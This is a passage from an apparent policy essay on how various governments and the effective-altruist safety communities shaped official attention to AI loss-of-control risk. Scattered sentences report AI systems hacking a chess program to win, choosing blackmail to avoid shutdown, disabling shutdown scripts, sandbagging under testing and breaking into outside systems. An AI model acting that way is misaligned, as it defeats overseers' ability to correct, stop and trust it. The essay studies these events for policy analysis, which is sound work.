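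Prime ministers have an incentive to credit official advisers and chief executives over campaigners, so ControlAI may have had an effect even though Burnham did not mention it. Dozens of MPs had asked for something more radical before he spoke, which may have made his proposal look moderate. But the timing and content of the proposal suggest that the institute and the companies had more influence on it. The government had rejected the campaigners' demand in September, and none of Burnham's four principles would ban anything.

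The institute's part in this is probably the communities' most lasting contribution in Britain. Burnham credited Sunak with creating it and called it a "global asset". In 2023 the communities had supplied some of its concepts, partners and senior staff. By 2026, two prime ministers later, it could write directly to the head of government and expect an answer. Haas's theory predicts this kind of lasting influence for experts who take posts inside the state. Civil servants with no connection to the communities might have written much the same letter in 2026, since any competent tester could by then obtain the evidence about AI building AI, but Britain would have had far fewer such testers without the institute.

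The American institute did not have that protection. It began with a tenth of the money and no law establishing it, and Biden's appointees had set it up under an order that his successor could cancel on his own. The communities had more members in the United States than in Britain, and better access to the government that created the institute. They lost that access with the election, and their numbers did not protect the institute. A dense community is not enough to hold a government's attention, although the British case suggests that it can help build an institution that does.

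The communities were present before, during and after the American reversal, so their presence does not explain it. A government may still have needed them in order to act in 2023, but comparing a country with itself over time cannot show whether it did.

### The collapse of FTX

The communities changed before the governments did, when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. His Future Fund, which had promised more than $100 million in grants since February, closed, and its staff resigned. Effective altruism lost one of its richest donors and much of its good reputation.

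Official attention to AI began to rise a few months later, and 2023 was the best year AI safety had ever had in London and Washington. That year should have been a poor one if governments had been responding to the communities' spending at the time or to their reputation. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud on 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley summit.

This case is less informative than it first appears, because OpenAI released ChatGPT only 19 days after the bankruptcy, greatly increasing attention just when the collapse might have reduced it. The communities had lost money, but they still had their institutes, papers and trained researchers, and Open Philanthropy and Tallinn kept funding them. The collapse therefore counts against the idea that donors were buying government attention month by month, but it is consistent with governments drawing on expertise that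 donors had paid for over many years.

In early 2023 the FTX fraud scandal was fresh and serious, yet ministers still appointed people with ties to effective altruism because they wanted what those people knew. By 2026 the scandal had faded, but such ties had become a liability in Washington. The movement's reputation in government depended less on what effective altruists had done than on whether the government wanted the policies they supported.

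### Too close to the companies?

Some critics who fear AI as much as effective altruists do have begun to treat the movement as an obstacle. In an essay published on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Williams argues that effective altruism has grown too close to AI companies to restrain them and too open to handing the future over to AI. The essay calls for "humanists" to take the lead instead. In the same magazine, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, has argued that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to create a universe full of blissful AIs.

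The financial part of this argument is the easiest to check because the donors were early investors in Anthropic. If a law slowed the leading companies, donors could lose money and their friends at those companies could lose their jobs. This can matter even when everyone acts in good faith, since people tend to find reasons for policies that suit them.

One argument for taking part is that somebody will build advanced AI whether or not effective altruists are involved, so it is better for the most careful developers to lead. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes this as one side of a strategic dispute among safety advocates, in which the other side wants to persuade developers to stop making their models more capable. People inside a company can also see dangers early and warn officials, which outsiders cannot do.

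Burnham's account gives the reply some support, because the companies' warnings, including Anthropic's, influenced him. Trump's voluntary pact supports Williams, because it left the companies to police themselves. The conflict of interest is also less clear-cut than either side suggests, since Tallinn profits if Anthropic does well but helps fund ControlAI, which wants to outlaw the superintelligence that the leading companies are racing to build. A harder test may come if the new Congress takes up a law that would slow every frontier developer, including Anthropic, because donors who own Anthropic shares would have to decide whether to support it.

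## Countries with many members where governments moved later

The Netherlands and Estonia have more effective altruists per person than Britain, and Australia has more than the United States. Germany has the third-largest number of effective altruists of any country, and Switzerland has had an active community since the movement's early years. Yet by the end of 2023 none of these five governments had done much about the risk of losing control of AI beyond supporting the Bletchley Declaration, which suggests that having many members is not enough to make a government worry. Estonia joined the declaration only through the European Union, while the other four endorsed it in their own names. Its phrase "unintended issues of control" is probably the first clear official mention of the danger in most of these countries, but Britain drafted it. Each government's own later documents and spending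 are better evidence of its concern.

### The Netherlands

The safety communities' vocabulary reached the Dutch parliament early. In *Motie van het lid Dekker-Abdulaziz*, on 28 March 2023, Dekker-Abdulaziz (2023), an MP for the liberal party D66, asked the government to explore ways to encourage research on "AI safety", for instance through the national science funder. She used the English term "AI alignment", much as British officials had written "non-aligned" in their 2021 strategy. She used it to mean keeping AI applications in line with society's norms and values, without the fear that usually accompanies the term, and credited the idea to a council that advises the government on long-term policy.

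Ministers showed little interest. In the budget debate that September, Laurens Dassen, the leader of the pro-European party Volt, asked for a broad analysis of AI's effects on jobs, government and human rights. The trade magazine Computable reported that Mark Rutte, then prime minister, expected such an analysis to produce a lot of bureaucracy. He asked Dassen to wait for a junior minister's paper on generative AI. Rutte's coalition had collapsed in July, so he was leading a caretaker government with little authority to start anything new. Meanwhile, Sunak was preparing the Bletchley summit.

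In December 2024 the two Dutch intelligence services and the national counterterrorism coordinator concluded that AI able to gain control over people was "for now" no threat to national security, and that the chance of its becoming one was "very small". They were more worried about people deliberately misusing AI. Nicolaï (2026), a senator for the Party for the Animals, quoted their conclusion in *Vragen van het lid Nicolaï (PvdD)*. In 2025 the government's foreign policy advisers, the Adviesraad Internationale Vraagstukken, noted that some experts call AI an existential danger, but wrote more about the power of technology companies.

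The government's position began to shift in 2026. In April Willemijn Aerdts, the junior minister for the digital economy, told MPs that she shared experts' concern about what autonomous AI assistants could do to safety, privacy and human control (Aerdts (2026), in *Antwoord van staatssecretaris Aerdts (Economische Zaken en Klimaat)*). In June, after an American export-control decision, Anthropic switched off its two newest models, and nobody had warned the Dutch government. Two D66 MPs then asked why the Netherlands, unlike Britain, had no institute to test the models its economy depended on. Aerdts replied that officials were looking into setting up an independent institute on the British model (Aerdts (2026), in *Beantwoording Kamervragen over het wereldwijd uitschakelen van Anthropic's Fable- en Mythos-modellen*). Most of the MPs' 23 questions were about dependence on American companies,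 and none was about AI escaping human control.

Dassen raised AI again in September. EenVandaag's *AI doet steeds meer uit zichzelf* (2026) reports that others dismissed his worries on the first day of the annual budget debate. But on 17 September Rob Jetten, the new prime minister, welcomed his proposal for a safety institute. Nieuws.nl's *Jetten wil ook AI-veiligheidsinstituut in Nederland* (2026) reports that Jetten would prefer to build it with France, Britain and Germany, which already had such bodies. Nine days later, news broke that OpenAI's models had tried, without instructions, to break into American government websites. Nicolaï asked whether earlier incidents of this kind had changed the intelligence services' assessment.

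By November the government was still exploring the idea of a new institute. Gore-Langton's *Cabinet sets out AI plan, seeks partners beyond US and China* (2026) reported that an advisory report was due in December, three months later than Aerdts had expected. Dassen called the government's AI plan a "toothless tiger" because it contained almost no new money. The institute would look out for risks such as cyberattacks and disinformation, according to IO+'s *Kabinet kiest eigen AI-koers met 120 miljoen euro* (2026). If it opens, it will open more than three years after Britain's, and its remit may not include loss of control.

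The Netherlands had campaigners warning about the risk of losing control of AI. The Existential Risk Observatory has campaigned from Amsterdam since 2021, and Joep Meindertsma started the protest group PauseAI in Utrecht in 2023. Both mostly address the public, and there is no good evidence that either had regular access to ministers in 2023. There is also no known Dutch counterpart to Henry de Zoete, who worked in the UK prime minister's office and could arrange a briefing.

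Dutch effective altruists also tend to be a little older than British ones but have spent slightly less time in the movement, according to *EA Survey 2024*. British respondents leaned slightly more toward long-term risks such as AI, but the gap is too small to explain much. However, a newer community would have had fewer people senior enough to advise a minister in 2023.

### Australia

Australia set up a safety institute sooner than the Netherlands, but two years after Britain. The Labor Party had promised one before the 2025 election (Startup Daily, *The Australian government is launching an AI safety institute*, 2025), and two ministers announced it that November (Ayres and Charlton, *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*). Ministerial briefings released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (*Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2026) describe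 the institute as a branch of the department with four teams and no statutory powers. It monitors new AI abilities and risks, tests advanced models, advises regulators and works with other countries' institutes. It has A$29.8 million for its first four years, or about A$7.5 million a year, well under a tenth of the British institute's budget.

Loss of control is part of the institute's work. Job advertisements from before it opened, quoted on the blog hey.paris, listed "loss-of-control scenarios" among its subjects, along with weapons and hacking. In the 2026 speech *AI Safety Forum*, Charlton, the assistant minister responsible, told an audience in Sydney that the defining question was "whether humans remain in control of what AI does". He described a model that hacked a chess program to avoid losing, and another that chose blackmail in a simulation to prevent its own shutdown. The institute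 supports a project at CSIRO, the national science agency, on how people can oversee very capable systems. With the Gradient Institute, a non-profit in Sydney, it also studies what can go wrong when many AI agents interact.

Australian officials justified the institute partly by citing promises to other governments. They advised ministers that announcing it would reaffirm the country's commitments as a signatory of the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris declarations. Failure First, a website on AI safety, also describes the institute as formally fulfilling what Australia agreed to at Bletchley and Seoul. There was also a domestic reason, since an institute without powers let ministers show concern while avoiding a general law. The Australian broadcaster ABC News (2026) reported that the institute followed the government's decision to drop plans for a single AI act and a central regulator. Sunak had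 been drawn to an institute partly for the same reason.

Good Ancestors, a think tank with roots in effective altruism, coordinates Australians for AI Safety, which asked the parties in 2025 for both an AI safety institute and an AI act. Labor delivered the institute but not the act. The campaign may have kept ministers to a promise they had already made abroad, but a powerful campaign would probably have won the act too. In January 2026 Good Ancestors surveyed 139 safety professionals, and Failure First reports that 77% wanted the institute to have an operating budget of at least A$25 million, more than three times its average annual funding.

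The government now listens to these groups, along with many others. In April 2026 the department held information sessions for unions, industry groups, community advocates and non-profits. Charlton thanked the safety forum's organisers for their work and said his department's staff included people who had come from the British institute and Google DeepMind.

Some of the Australians who might have pressed for this earlier had moved abroad. OscarD, one of them, thought Australia was a large net exporter of effective altruists. Toby Ord, who grew up in Melbourne, was advising the British Parliament. A survey of where members live counts these emigrants in their new country, so part of Britain's strength came from communities elsewhere.

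### Germany, Switzerland and Estonia

In 2023, German ministers mainly wanted to protect a young industry. In November, weeks after endorsing the Bletchley Declaration, Germany joined France and Italy in opposing binding rules for foundation models in the EU's AI Act. The three governments wanted companies to follow codes of conduct instead. Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg start-up that Germany hoped would become a national champion, had lobbied for that outcome. Germany was not among the ten members that launched an international network of safety institutes a year later, so the German body that Jetten mentioned came after that.

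Germany's dedicated AI safety organisations were new or had moved away. The KIRA Center in Berlin was too new to have much influence in 2023, though its founder, Daniel Privitera, later helped lead the writing of the *International AI Safety Report*. The Center on Long-Term Risk grew out of a German-speaking group of effective altruists, had its office in Berlin until about 2020, and is now in London.

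AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit in Berlin and Zurich that campaigns for accountable AI, is a better-known voice in German-speaking countries. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp accept that long-term risks deserve attention, but object to treating superintelligence as inevitable. They argue that the probabilities in longtermist calculations are personal judgements that look like measurements, and that the huge numbers these calculations produce draw attention away from rights and democracy. This argument may have made some German and Swiss officials more sceptical, but it can't explain why their governments acted later than Britain's, because the Ada Lovelace Institute and others were making similar points in London.

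Switzerland has capable researchers and a Swiss donor, Macroscopic Ventures, but much of the money has gone to projects abroad. Its community is also poorly placed to lobby in Bern. *EA Survey 2024* found that 62% of respondents living in Switzerland came from other countries and at least a third were students. The best-known policy group, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, is in Geneva and works mainly with the United Nations. In February 2025 the Swiss government decided to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to adapt existing laws where necessary. It did not create a safety institute. Geneva is due to host the next international AI summit in 2027, which will give Swiss ministers a reason they did not have in 2023 to take up the subject.

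Estonia fits least well with the idea that members or money explain government concern. It has by far the highest density of effective altruists in the survey, and Jaan Tallinn, one of the world's largest donors to AI safety, is Estonian. Tallinn has also served on an academic board that advises the Estonian president, whose office is largely ceremonial. Yet the government has concentrated on using AI in public services and schools. It has no AI safety institute, and anything it may have written about loss of control before 2024 attracted no notice.

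Tallinn's money mostly went to London, Cambridge and California. In a discussion of OscarD's figures, Julia Wise, who works at the Centre for Effective Altruism, thought Tallinn's long-standing interest was one reason for the Estonian community's size. A local organiser replied that, as far as he knew, Tallinn had not given significant sums to build it. Another attributed its success to luck and a few active organisers early on. The community teaches introductory courses and helps members choose careers, work that has little to do with drafting policy. A donor and a dense membership evidently do not make a government concerned unless some of the donor's money pays for people to advise it.

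### Canada's two scientists

Canada allows scientific authority to be examined separately from community membership. Its community is moderate in size, but Yoshua Bengio lives in Montreal and Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. Neither came from effective altruism or the rationalist community. Both became publicly alarmed in spring 2023, when Bengio signed the letter calling for a pause in training large models and Hinton left Google to speak freely.

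Canada's slower response suggests that having eminent scientists was not enough to make a government act early. Bengio already had access to the federal government, having co-chaired its advisory council on AI since 2019. But the AI bill it introduced in 2022 was mostly about biased or harmful decisions by high-impact systems, and in September 2023 ministers added only a voluntary code for generative AI. The British government made more use of Bengio's warning. By then he was on the advisory board of its taskforce, and it soon asked him to chair the international scientific report on AI risks.

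Canada then moved faster than the other late countries. In April 2024, five months after Bletchley, Justin Trudeau's government promised C$50 million for a Canadian AI Safety Institute, which opened that November to fund and carry out research on the risks of advanced AI. The parliamentary session ended in January 2025 before the AI bill had passed. A new AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that year that he wanted less emphasis on warnings and regulation, but the institute survived. As Müller and Spielkamp mention, it now supports the Alignment Project, a British-led research fund. In May 2026 it signed an agreement with Australia's institute.

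The scientists probably helped Canada act within months of Bletchley instead of years. They can't have been the only cause, because Canada had also signed the declaration and would have stood out without an institute once Britain, the United States and Japan each had one. Cohere, the country's leading maker of language models, was an opposing influence. Shortly before the Bletchley summit, its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, called the fear of extinction a distraction.

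The Canadian safety community played a smaller part. AI Governance and Safety Canada, a non-profit, gave evidence to Parliament on the AI bill, but its members had far less standing than Bengio. He is now closely connected to the communities' donors, having founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build safer AI systems, in 2025 with money from Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, among others. But in early 2023 he was mainly a famous scientist who had changed his mind, which made his warning more persuasive to people outside the communities.

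### France, Mistral and the Paris summit

France also had an eminent scientist in LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, but he has long dismissed the idea that AI will escape human control. He sat on the commission that advised the French government on AI in 2023 and 2024, with Arthur Mensch, chief executive of Mistral, and Cédric O, a former digital minister who had become an adviser to the company. In its March 2024 report, the commission called for heavy investment and warned against excessive pessimism.

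Former DeepMind and Meta researchers founded Mistral in Paris only in April 2023. It quickly became Europe's best hope of competing with American companies, and President Emmanuel Macron argued that strict rules on foundation models would hold back European firms. So having an AI company nearby doesn't make a government fear losing control. The effect depended on what the company's leaders believed and whether the company was ahead or behind. DeepMind's leaders took the danger seriously and told Sunak so, while Mistral's wanted room to catch up.

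France's safety organisations were too new to offer much of a counterweight. SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, began in 2023, and the Centre pour la sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), which studies and explains AI risks, followed in 2024. In January 2025 the government created INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI and its security. INESIA is a partnership of existing public bodies rather than a new organisation, and is coordinated by the office that handles defence and national security for the prime minister.

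The institute was set up just before the summit that France hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The summit continued the series that began at Bletchley, but Macron changed its purpose. He called it the AI Action Summit, made trust in AI only one of its five themes, and announced €109 billion of investment in France. Bengio's group had finished its first full scientific report for the summit. The report discussed loss of control but got little attention. About 60 countries signed a final statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. JD Vance, the American vice president, told delegates that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a missed opportunity.

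Macron was as free to choose the agenda as Sunak had been in 2023, and he had far more evidence of AI's dangers than Sunak did. The contrast between their summits suggests that much depended on the host. Aerdts told Dutch MPs that France and Germany are working with the European Commission on a public-private body to build frontier AI systems.

### Loss of control in European law

The European Union nevertheless went further than any of these countries by requiring companies to assess the risk of losing control of AI. Ursula von der Leyen had quoted the extinction warning in September 2023, which makes the EU a borderline case of early attention. The AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, obliges companies whose models pose "systemic risk" to assess and reduce it. Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with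 human intent", wording taken from the Bletchley Declaration, which was issued at a British summit.

A recital is not binding, however, and the Act left the details to a code of practice. The Commission appointed independent experts to draft it, and about a thousand companies, researchers and other groups took part. The first draft, in November 2024, listed six systemic risks, including loss of control and large-scale discrimination. The final code, in July 2025, kept four that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Signing is voluntary, but it is the simplest way for a company to show that it complies with the Act.

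Much of this was due to the experts who led the drafting. They included Bengio, Privitera of the KIRA Center, Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Nitarshan Rajkumar, a researcher who had helped start Britain's taskforce. They worked with people from other backgrounds, including Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. No national government on the continent gave people from the safety communities such a direct role in writing rules. The Future of Life Institute had also lobbied in Brussels since 2021 to bring general-purpose AI into the Act, and The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, had an office there.

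European politicians had already decided to regulate for their own reasons, though. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 as a law on product safety and fundamental rights, and the release of ChatGPT led lawmakers to add rules for large models. Without the communities' experts, the EU would very likely still have had a code for these models, but the code might have kept discrimination among the compulsory risks and treated loss of control as optional. Mistral signed the code, although it had earlier opposed binding rules, while Meta refused.

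### What the late movers lacked

The table compares the countries as they stood in 2023. The entries are judgements, and some depend on who attracted public attention.

| Country | Leading AI company | Large donor | Safety experts close to government | Leader who took up the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Moskovitz and Tuna | Several | Biden, in part |
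| Britain | Google DeepMind | Mostly from abroad | Several | Sunak |
| Netherlands | None | None | None known | None |
| Germany | Aleph Alpha, well behind | None | None known | None |
| Switzerland | None | Macroscopic Ventures | Mostly at the UN | None |
| Estonia | None | Tallinn | Tallinn himself | None |
| Australia | None | None | Few | None |
| Canada | Cohere, somewhat behind | None | Bengio | None |
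| France | Mistral, just founded | None | None known | None |

Donors matter least in this comparison. Estonia and Switzerland had them and did little, while Britain moved earlier with largely foreign funding. Experts close to government seem to help, but Canada had one of the best in the world and still did not act until the Bletchley summit. Only the United States and Britain had a company at the frontier in 2023, and only they had leaders who took up the subject. But a leader's interest explains little, since a government with such a leader has almost by definition begun to pay attention. The other factors can at most explain why such a leader had expertise and resources to draw on.

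The nine countries show that a dense community is not enough by itself to make a government fear losing control of AI. The Netherlands and Estonia both had one, and their governments were slow. This conclusion would be wrong only if the survey were badly wrong about both countries, which is unlikely. The nine cases can't show whether Britain and the United States needed their communities in order to act, because both had them. They also can't show whether a frontier company would have been enough without a community, because the only two countries with such a company also had large communities.

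Britain also influenced the governments that moved later. Dutch officials are studying an institute on the British model, and *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (2026), a report from the Dutch foreign policy institute Clingendael, treats the British institute as an example to learn from but not simply copy. Australia cited the declarations it had signed and hired staff from the British institute. The EU borrowed a sentence from the Bletchley Declaration and drew on some of the people behind British policy. These governments are therefore weak evidence about the influence of their own communities, but they suggest that the British community's influence also spread from Britain's government to others. Australia, for example, had signed a declaration whose ideas came partly from Oxford, even if its ministers had never met an effective altruist from Melbourne.

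## What happens where the communities are few

China is the hardest country to reconcile with the claim that governments worry about losing control of AI only if they have effective altruists or rationalists nearby. The movement's surveys find few members there, and the Communist Party allows little independent campaigning. Yet Chinese officials mentioned this risk before the Bletchley summit and have described it in more detail every year since 2024.

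### China's official texts

Scientists working with the Chinese state raised the subject well before ChatGPT. In 2019 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed research centre, published principles that encouraged research on the risks of superintelligence. In September 2021, the same month Britain published its national strategy, a committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology issued ethical norms that called for AI to always remain under human control. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), an English translation, notes that the committee specified no means of enforcement and no punishments.

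In July 2023 Britain chaired a United Nations Security Council meeting on AI. China's ambassador asked governments to prevent the technology from becoming "a runaway wild horse" and to make sure that people could "press the stop button at critical moments" (Zhang 2023, *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*). That October, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, China's foreign ministry published its Global AI Governance Initiative, in which it asked developers to keep AI under human control. It also supported discussing a new international institution, within the UN framework, to govern AI (MIRI 2026, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*).

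China therefore met the low standard for early attention, though neither text was mainly about this danger. Zhang also covered privacy, jobs, terrorism and poor countries' access to AI, and complained that an unnamed developed country sought "technological hegemony".

The clearest statements came later, in three versions of an AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, a national standards committee, writes the framework under the guidance of China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The table draws on The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) for the first two versions and on the Chinese text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) for the third.

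| Version | What it added on loss of control |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | Future AI might obtain resources by itself, make copies of itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control |
| September 2025 | A sudden leap in intelligence might come first; "preventing loss of control" becomes part of a governing principle |
| September 2026 | AI already shows signs of speeding up its own development; models may deceive testers, hide their abilities or refuse instructions |

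The latest version treats some of this as a present problem. It describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, performed worse on purpose when they noticed a test, or broke into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 attributes these cases to industry reports without naming any. The first closely resembles a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, a non-profit in California, and the second resembles work by Apollo Research in London. Both groups belong to the safety communities, so even a Chinese government text on losing control of AI seems to rest partly on those communities' experiments.

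The framework is not a law. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing concern about loss of control in the second version, but that version was not binding either. The third still makes innovation and development the first priority. It also lists foreign export controls among the risks to AI safety, because they could cut off China's supply of chips. The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, and officials use it for risks ranging from a runaway model to a trade embargo.

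At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Party leader Xi Jinping called for measures "to forestall loss of control". He was the first Chinese president to attend the conference. In May, the internet regulator and other agencies had issued guidelines for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to The Straits Times, the agencies told developers to improve at spotting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour, and named "operational loss of control" as a security risk.

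Loss of control does not appear to be China's main concern about AI. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, describes a September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, that listed six kinds of AI risk, beginning with political security. Chen worried about hostile forces spreading fake videos of leaders, and he proposed stronger Party leadership and better monitoring, not slower development. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarises a report by a major state-affiliated think tank, which accepted that very advanced AI might escape control but gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely to happen soon. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes a general view of AI as powerful but governable.

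Lee works for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank concerned with outcompeting China, so she has some reason to stress the differences. But the Chinese government's targets support her view. Officials want the use of AI agents and similar products to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and have set no comparable target for testing them.

### The scientists and their association

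A handful of senior academics did most of the persuading. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* *Institute*, base their account on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents. They trace worries about catastrophe among Chinese technical experts to at least the late 2010s. Four people stand out:

- Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing is China's only winner of the Turing Award. He told the Shanghai conference in 2024 that humanity would be "eliminated" if it did nothing.
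- Xue Lan, also at Tsinghua, advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and chaired the committee behind the 2021 norms.
- Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, led work on a set of AI principles as early as 2019.
- Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sits on a national committee on AI governance and briefed the Security Council at the meeting where Zhang spoke.

None of them needed a movement to be heard by the government. Chinese professors often advise senior officials, and Xi had sent Yao a public letter of praise. In Haas's terms, they already had a recognised claim to advise the government, which an epistemic community spends years trying to win.

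But their ideas came partly from abroad. Zeng signed both the pause letter from the Future of Life Institute and the extinction statement from the Center for AI Safety. Yao helps convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, at which Chinese and Western scientists sign joint warnings. Singer and colleagues think that the extinction statement and the invitation to Bletchley made the subject respectable in Chinese policy circles. At a conference in Beijing in June 2024, several Chinese panellists spoke favourably of a national safety institute in response to Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute. ChinaTalk's *Where’s China’s AI Safety Institute?* reports that Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, publicly called for one a month later.

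China thus shows that a government can name the danger without a sizeable community at home, but not what would have happened without the communities abroad, since Chinese scientists were reading and signing the same documents as British ones. The 2019 and 2021 texts are the best evidence of independent concern because they came before the open letters and the summit, though Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, on sale in Chinese since 2015, may have influenced them.

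The institute took a while to appear. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be competing for the role, and some put up websites. Elmgren and Guest (2024), in *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, had found several government-linked bodies already doing comparable work. In February 2025 most of these bodies joined to form the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), whose Chinese name puts development before safety. Its organisers launched it at the Paris summit.

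The association mainly represents China abroad. It does not test models itself, but some of its members do, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* describes a loose network with no secretariat and suggests that the government had not decided what it wanted. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) explains that other governments had also started a network of safety institutes without China. Having its own institute gave China a better claim to a seat. Singer and his colleagues believe that the government's support comes more from this wish to take part than from fear of catastrophe.

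At home the association has had modest results. In July 2025 it hosted the first main session on AI safety at the Shanghai conference, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Companies also repeated a set of safety promises under its name, but DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer at the time, did not join them. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* adds that no Chinese company that signed the 2024 Seoul summit commitments had fulfilled them, though compliance elsewhere was patchy too. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for extreme risks but keeps the results private.

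### Concordia AI and the limits on advocacy

Concordia AI, a small organisation in Beijing, is the nearest Chinese equivalent to the safety institutes of London and Berkeley. Its founder, Brian Tse, had been an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI when it was still part of Oxford University. Concordia AI convenes Chinese and foreign experts, advises companies and publishes research in Chinese and English. It helped the Shanghai AI Laboratory write a framework that sets "yellow lines" and "red lines" for dangerous abilities. Kwan Yee Ng, who works at Concordia AI, helped write the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

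Concordia AI also does some of the testing that the national association does not. In May 2026 it announced in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, that the leading models' safeguards against misuse were improving but their safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk scores had risen severalfold. Its Shanghai forum that summer brought together Yoshua Bengio, Xue Lan and the UN's technology envoy.

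Other groups in China do related work. Zeng runs an institute in Beijing that appears to test Chinese models for safety, and researchers at several universities work on alignment. But nobody in China could lobby legislators as ControlAI has in Britain. Foreign non-profits must register with the police and find an official sponsor, and the same Party runs the universities, the regulators and the legislature. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Party's aims for AI as a source of national strength seriously constrain companies and scientists. According to Lee, developers usually fear breaking the rules on political content more than any future catastrophe.

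Chinese experts can warn about AI, but they can't easily tell the public that the government is going too fast, so it is hard to know how many of them are worried. Foreigners also depend heavily on translations by Concordia AI, which wants China and the West to cooperate and so has a motive to choose hopeful material. But it often reports discouraging material, such as the think tank's low ranking of the danger, or the emergency-response standard in its *AI Safety in China #23* that barely covers frontier risks.

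### Japan, South Korea and Singapore

The three other Asian governments that moved quickly were mostly responding to other governments. Japan held the presidency of the G7 group of rich democracies in 2023 and led its talks on AI. In October, just before the Bletchley summit, the group published a code of conduct that listed one form of loss of control, models "making copies of themselves", among the risks developers should examine. The wording came, with little change, from promises that American companies had made to the White House in July.

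Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, announced a Japanese AI safety institute in December 2023, and it opened in February 2024. South Korea co-hosted the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, and opened its own institute that November. Singapore gave the role to the Digital Trust Centre, which already existed at Nanyang Technological University, in May 2024. The dates suggest that summits and the wish to join an international group of institutes prompted all three countries to act, and no public account credits a local safety group.

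| Country | Where the official body sits | Who leads or led it | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | A network centred on Tsinghua University | Senior academics | Speaking for China abroad |
| Japan | A government agency for information technology | Akiko Murakami, formerly of IBM and an insurance company | Guides to evaluation and red-teaming, standards |
| South Korea | A state electronics research institute | Kim Myuhng-joo, a professor of information security | Evaluation, policy and research |
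| Singapore | A university centre for digital trust | Lam Kwok-Yan, a professor who works on cybersecurity | Testing methods, safe design, checks on AI-made content |
| India | A network of universities and other bodies | Coordinated by the IT ministry | Bias, deepfakes, privacy, explaining AI's decisions |

The leaders' careers help to explain the work. Japan's September 2024 guide to evaluating AI has ten headings, including toxic output, misinformation, fairness, privacy and robustness, but loss of control is not one of them. An information security specialist or an insurer's technology chief would naturally draw up such a list, and most Japanese companies would find it useful because they use AI models more than they build frontier ones.

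South Korea paid more attention to loss of control. Its science ministry listed it with technical limits and human misuse as the three sources of risk for the institute to study. The ministers' statement from the Seoul summit also mentioned models that evade human oversight by deception or by replicating themselves. The country's AI law, in force since January 2026, sets safety requirements for models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. The Korean government took up the concern, but much of the detail came from abroad.

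Singapore has contributed in a different way. With Japan, it led an exercise in which several institutes tested whether models' safeguards held up in ten languages, including Malay, Telugu and Swahili. British and American testers working in English would have missed some of the failures. Singapore also brought Chinese, American and European scientists together to agree on research priorities. The second edition of the resulting document, the *Singapore Consensus*, gives loss of control a good deal of attention. Those priorities reflect the scientists who took part, including Bengio, Tegmark and Stuart Russell, more than the daily work of the university centre.

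All three countries have local safety groups. Japan has the AI Alignment Network, which Japanese AI researchers founded in 2023, and a discussion group called AI Safety Tokyo. Singapore has an AI safety hub that opened in 2024. These groups are young, and they mostly train people and hold events.

### India and the New Delhi summit

India announced its safety institute in January 2025. Singer and colleagues point out that neither India nor France, which announced its own institute the same month, mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control. The Indian institute spreads its work across universities, and its early projects dealt with biased systems, faked images and privacy. Those are sensible first concerns for a country with hundreds of millions of new internet users and more than twenty official languages.

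The Indian government's AI guidelines of November 2025 include loss of control in a list of risks. A committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, drafted them. Ravindran also represented India on the panel that advises the international report. Here, too, a senior scientist did work that a think tank might have done in London.

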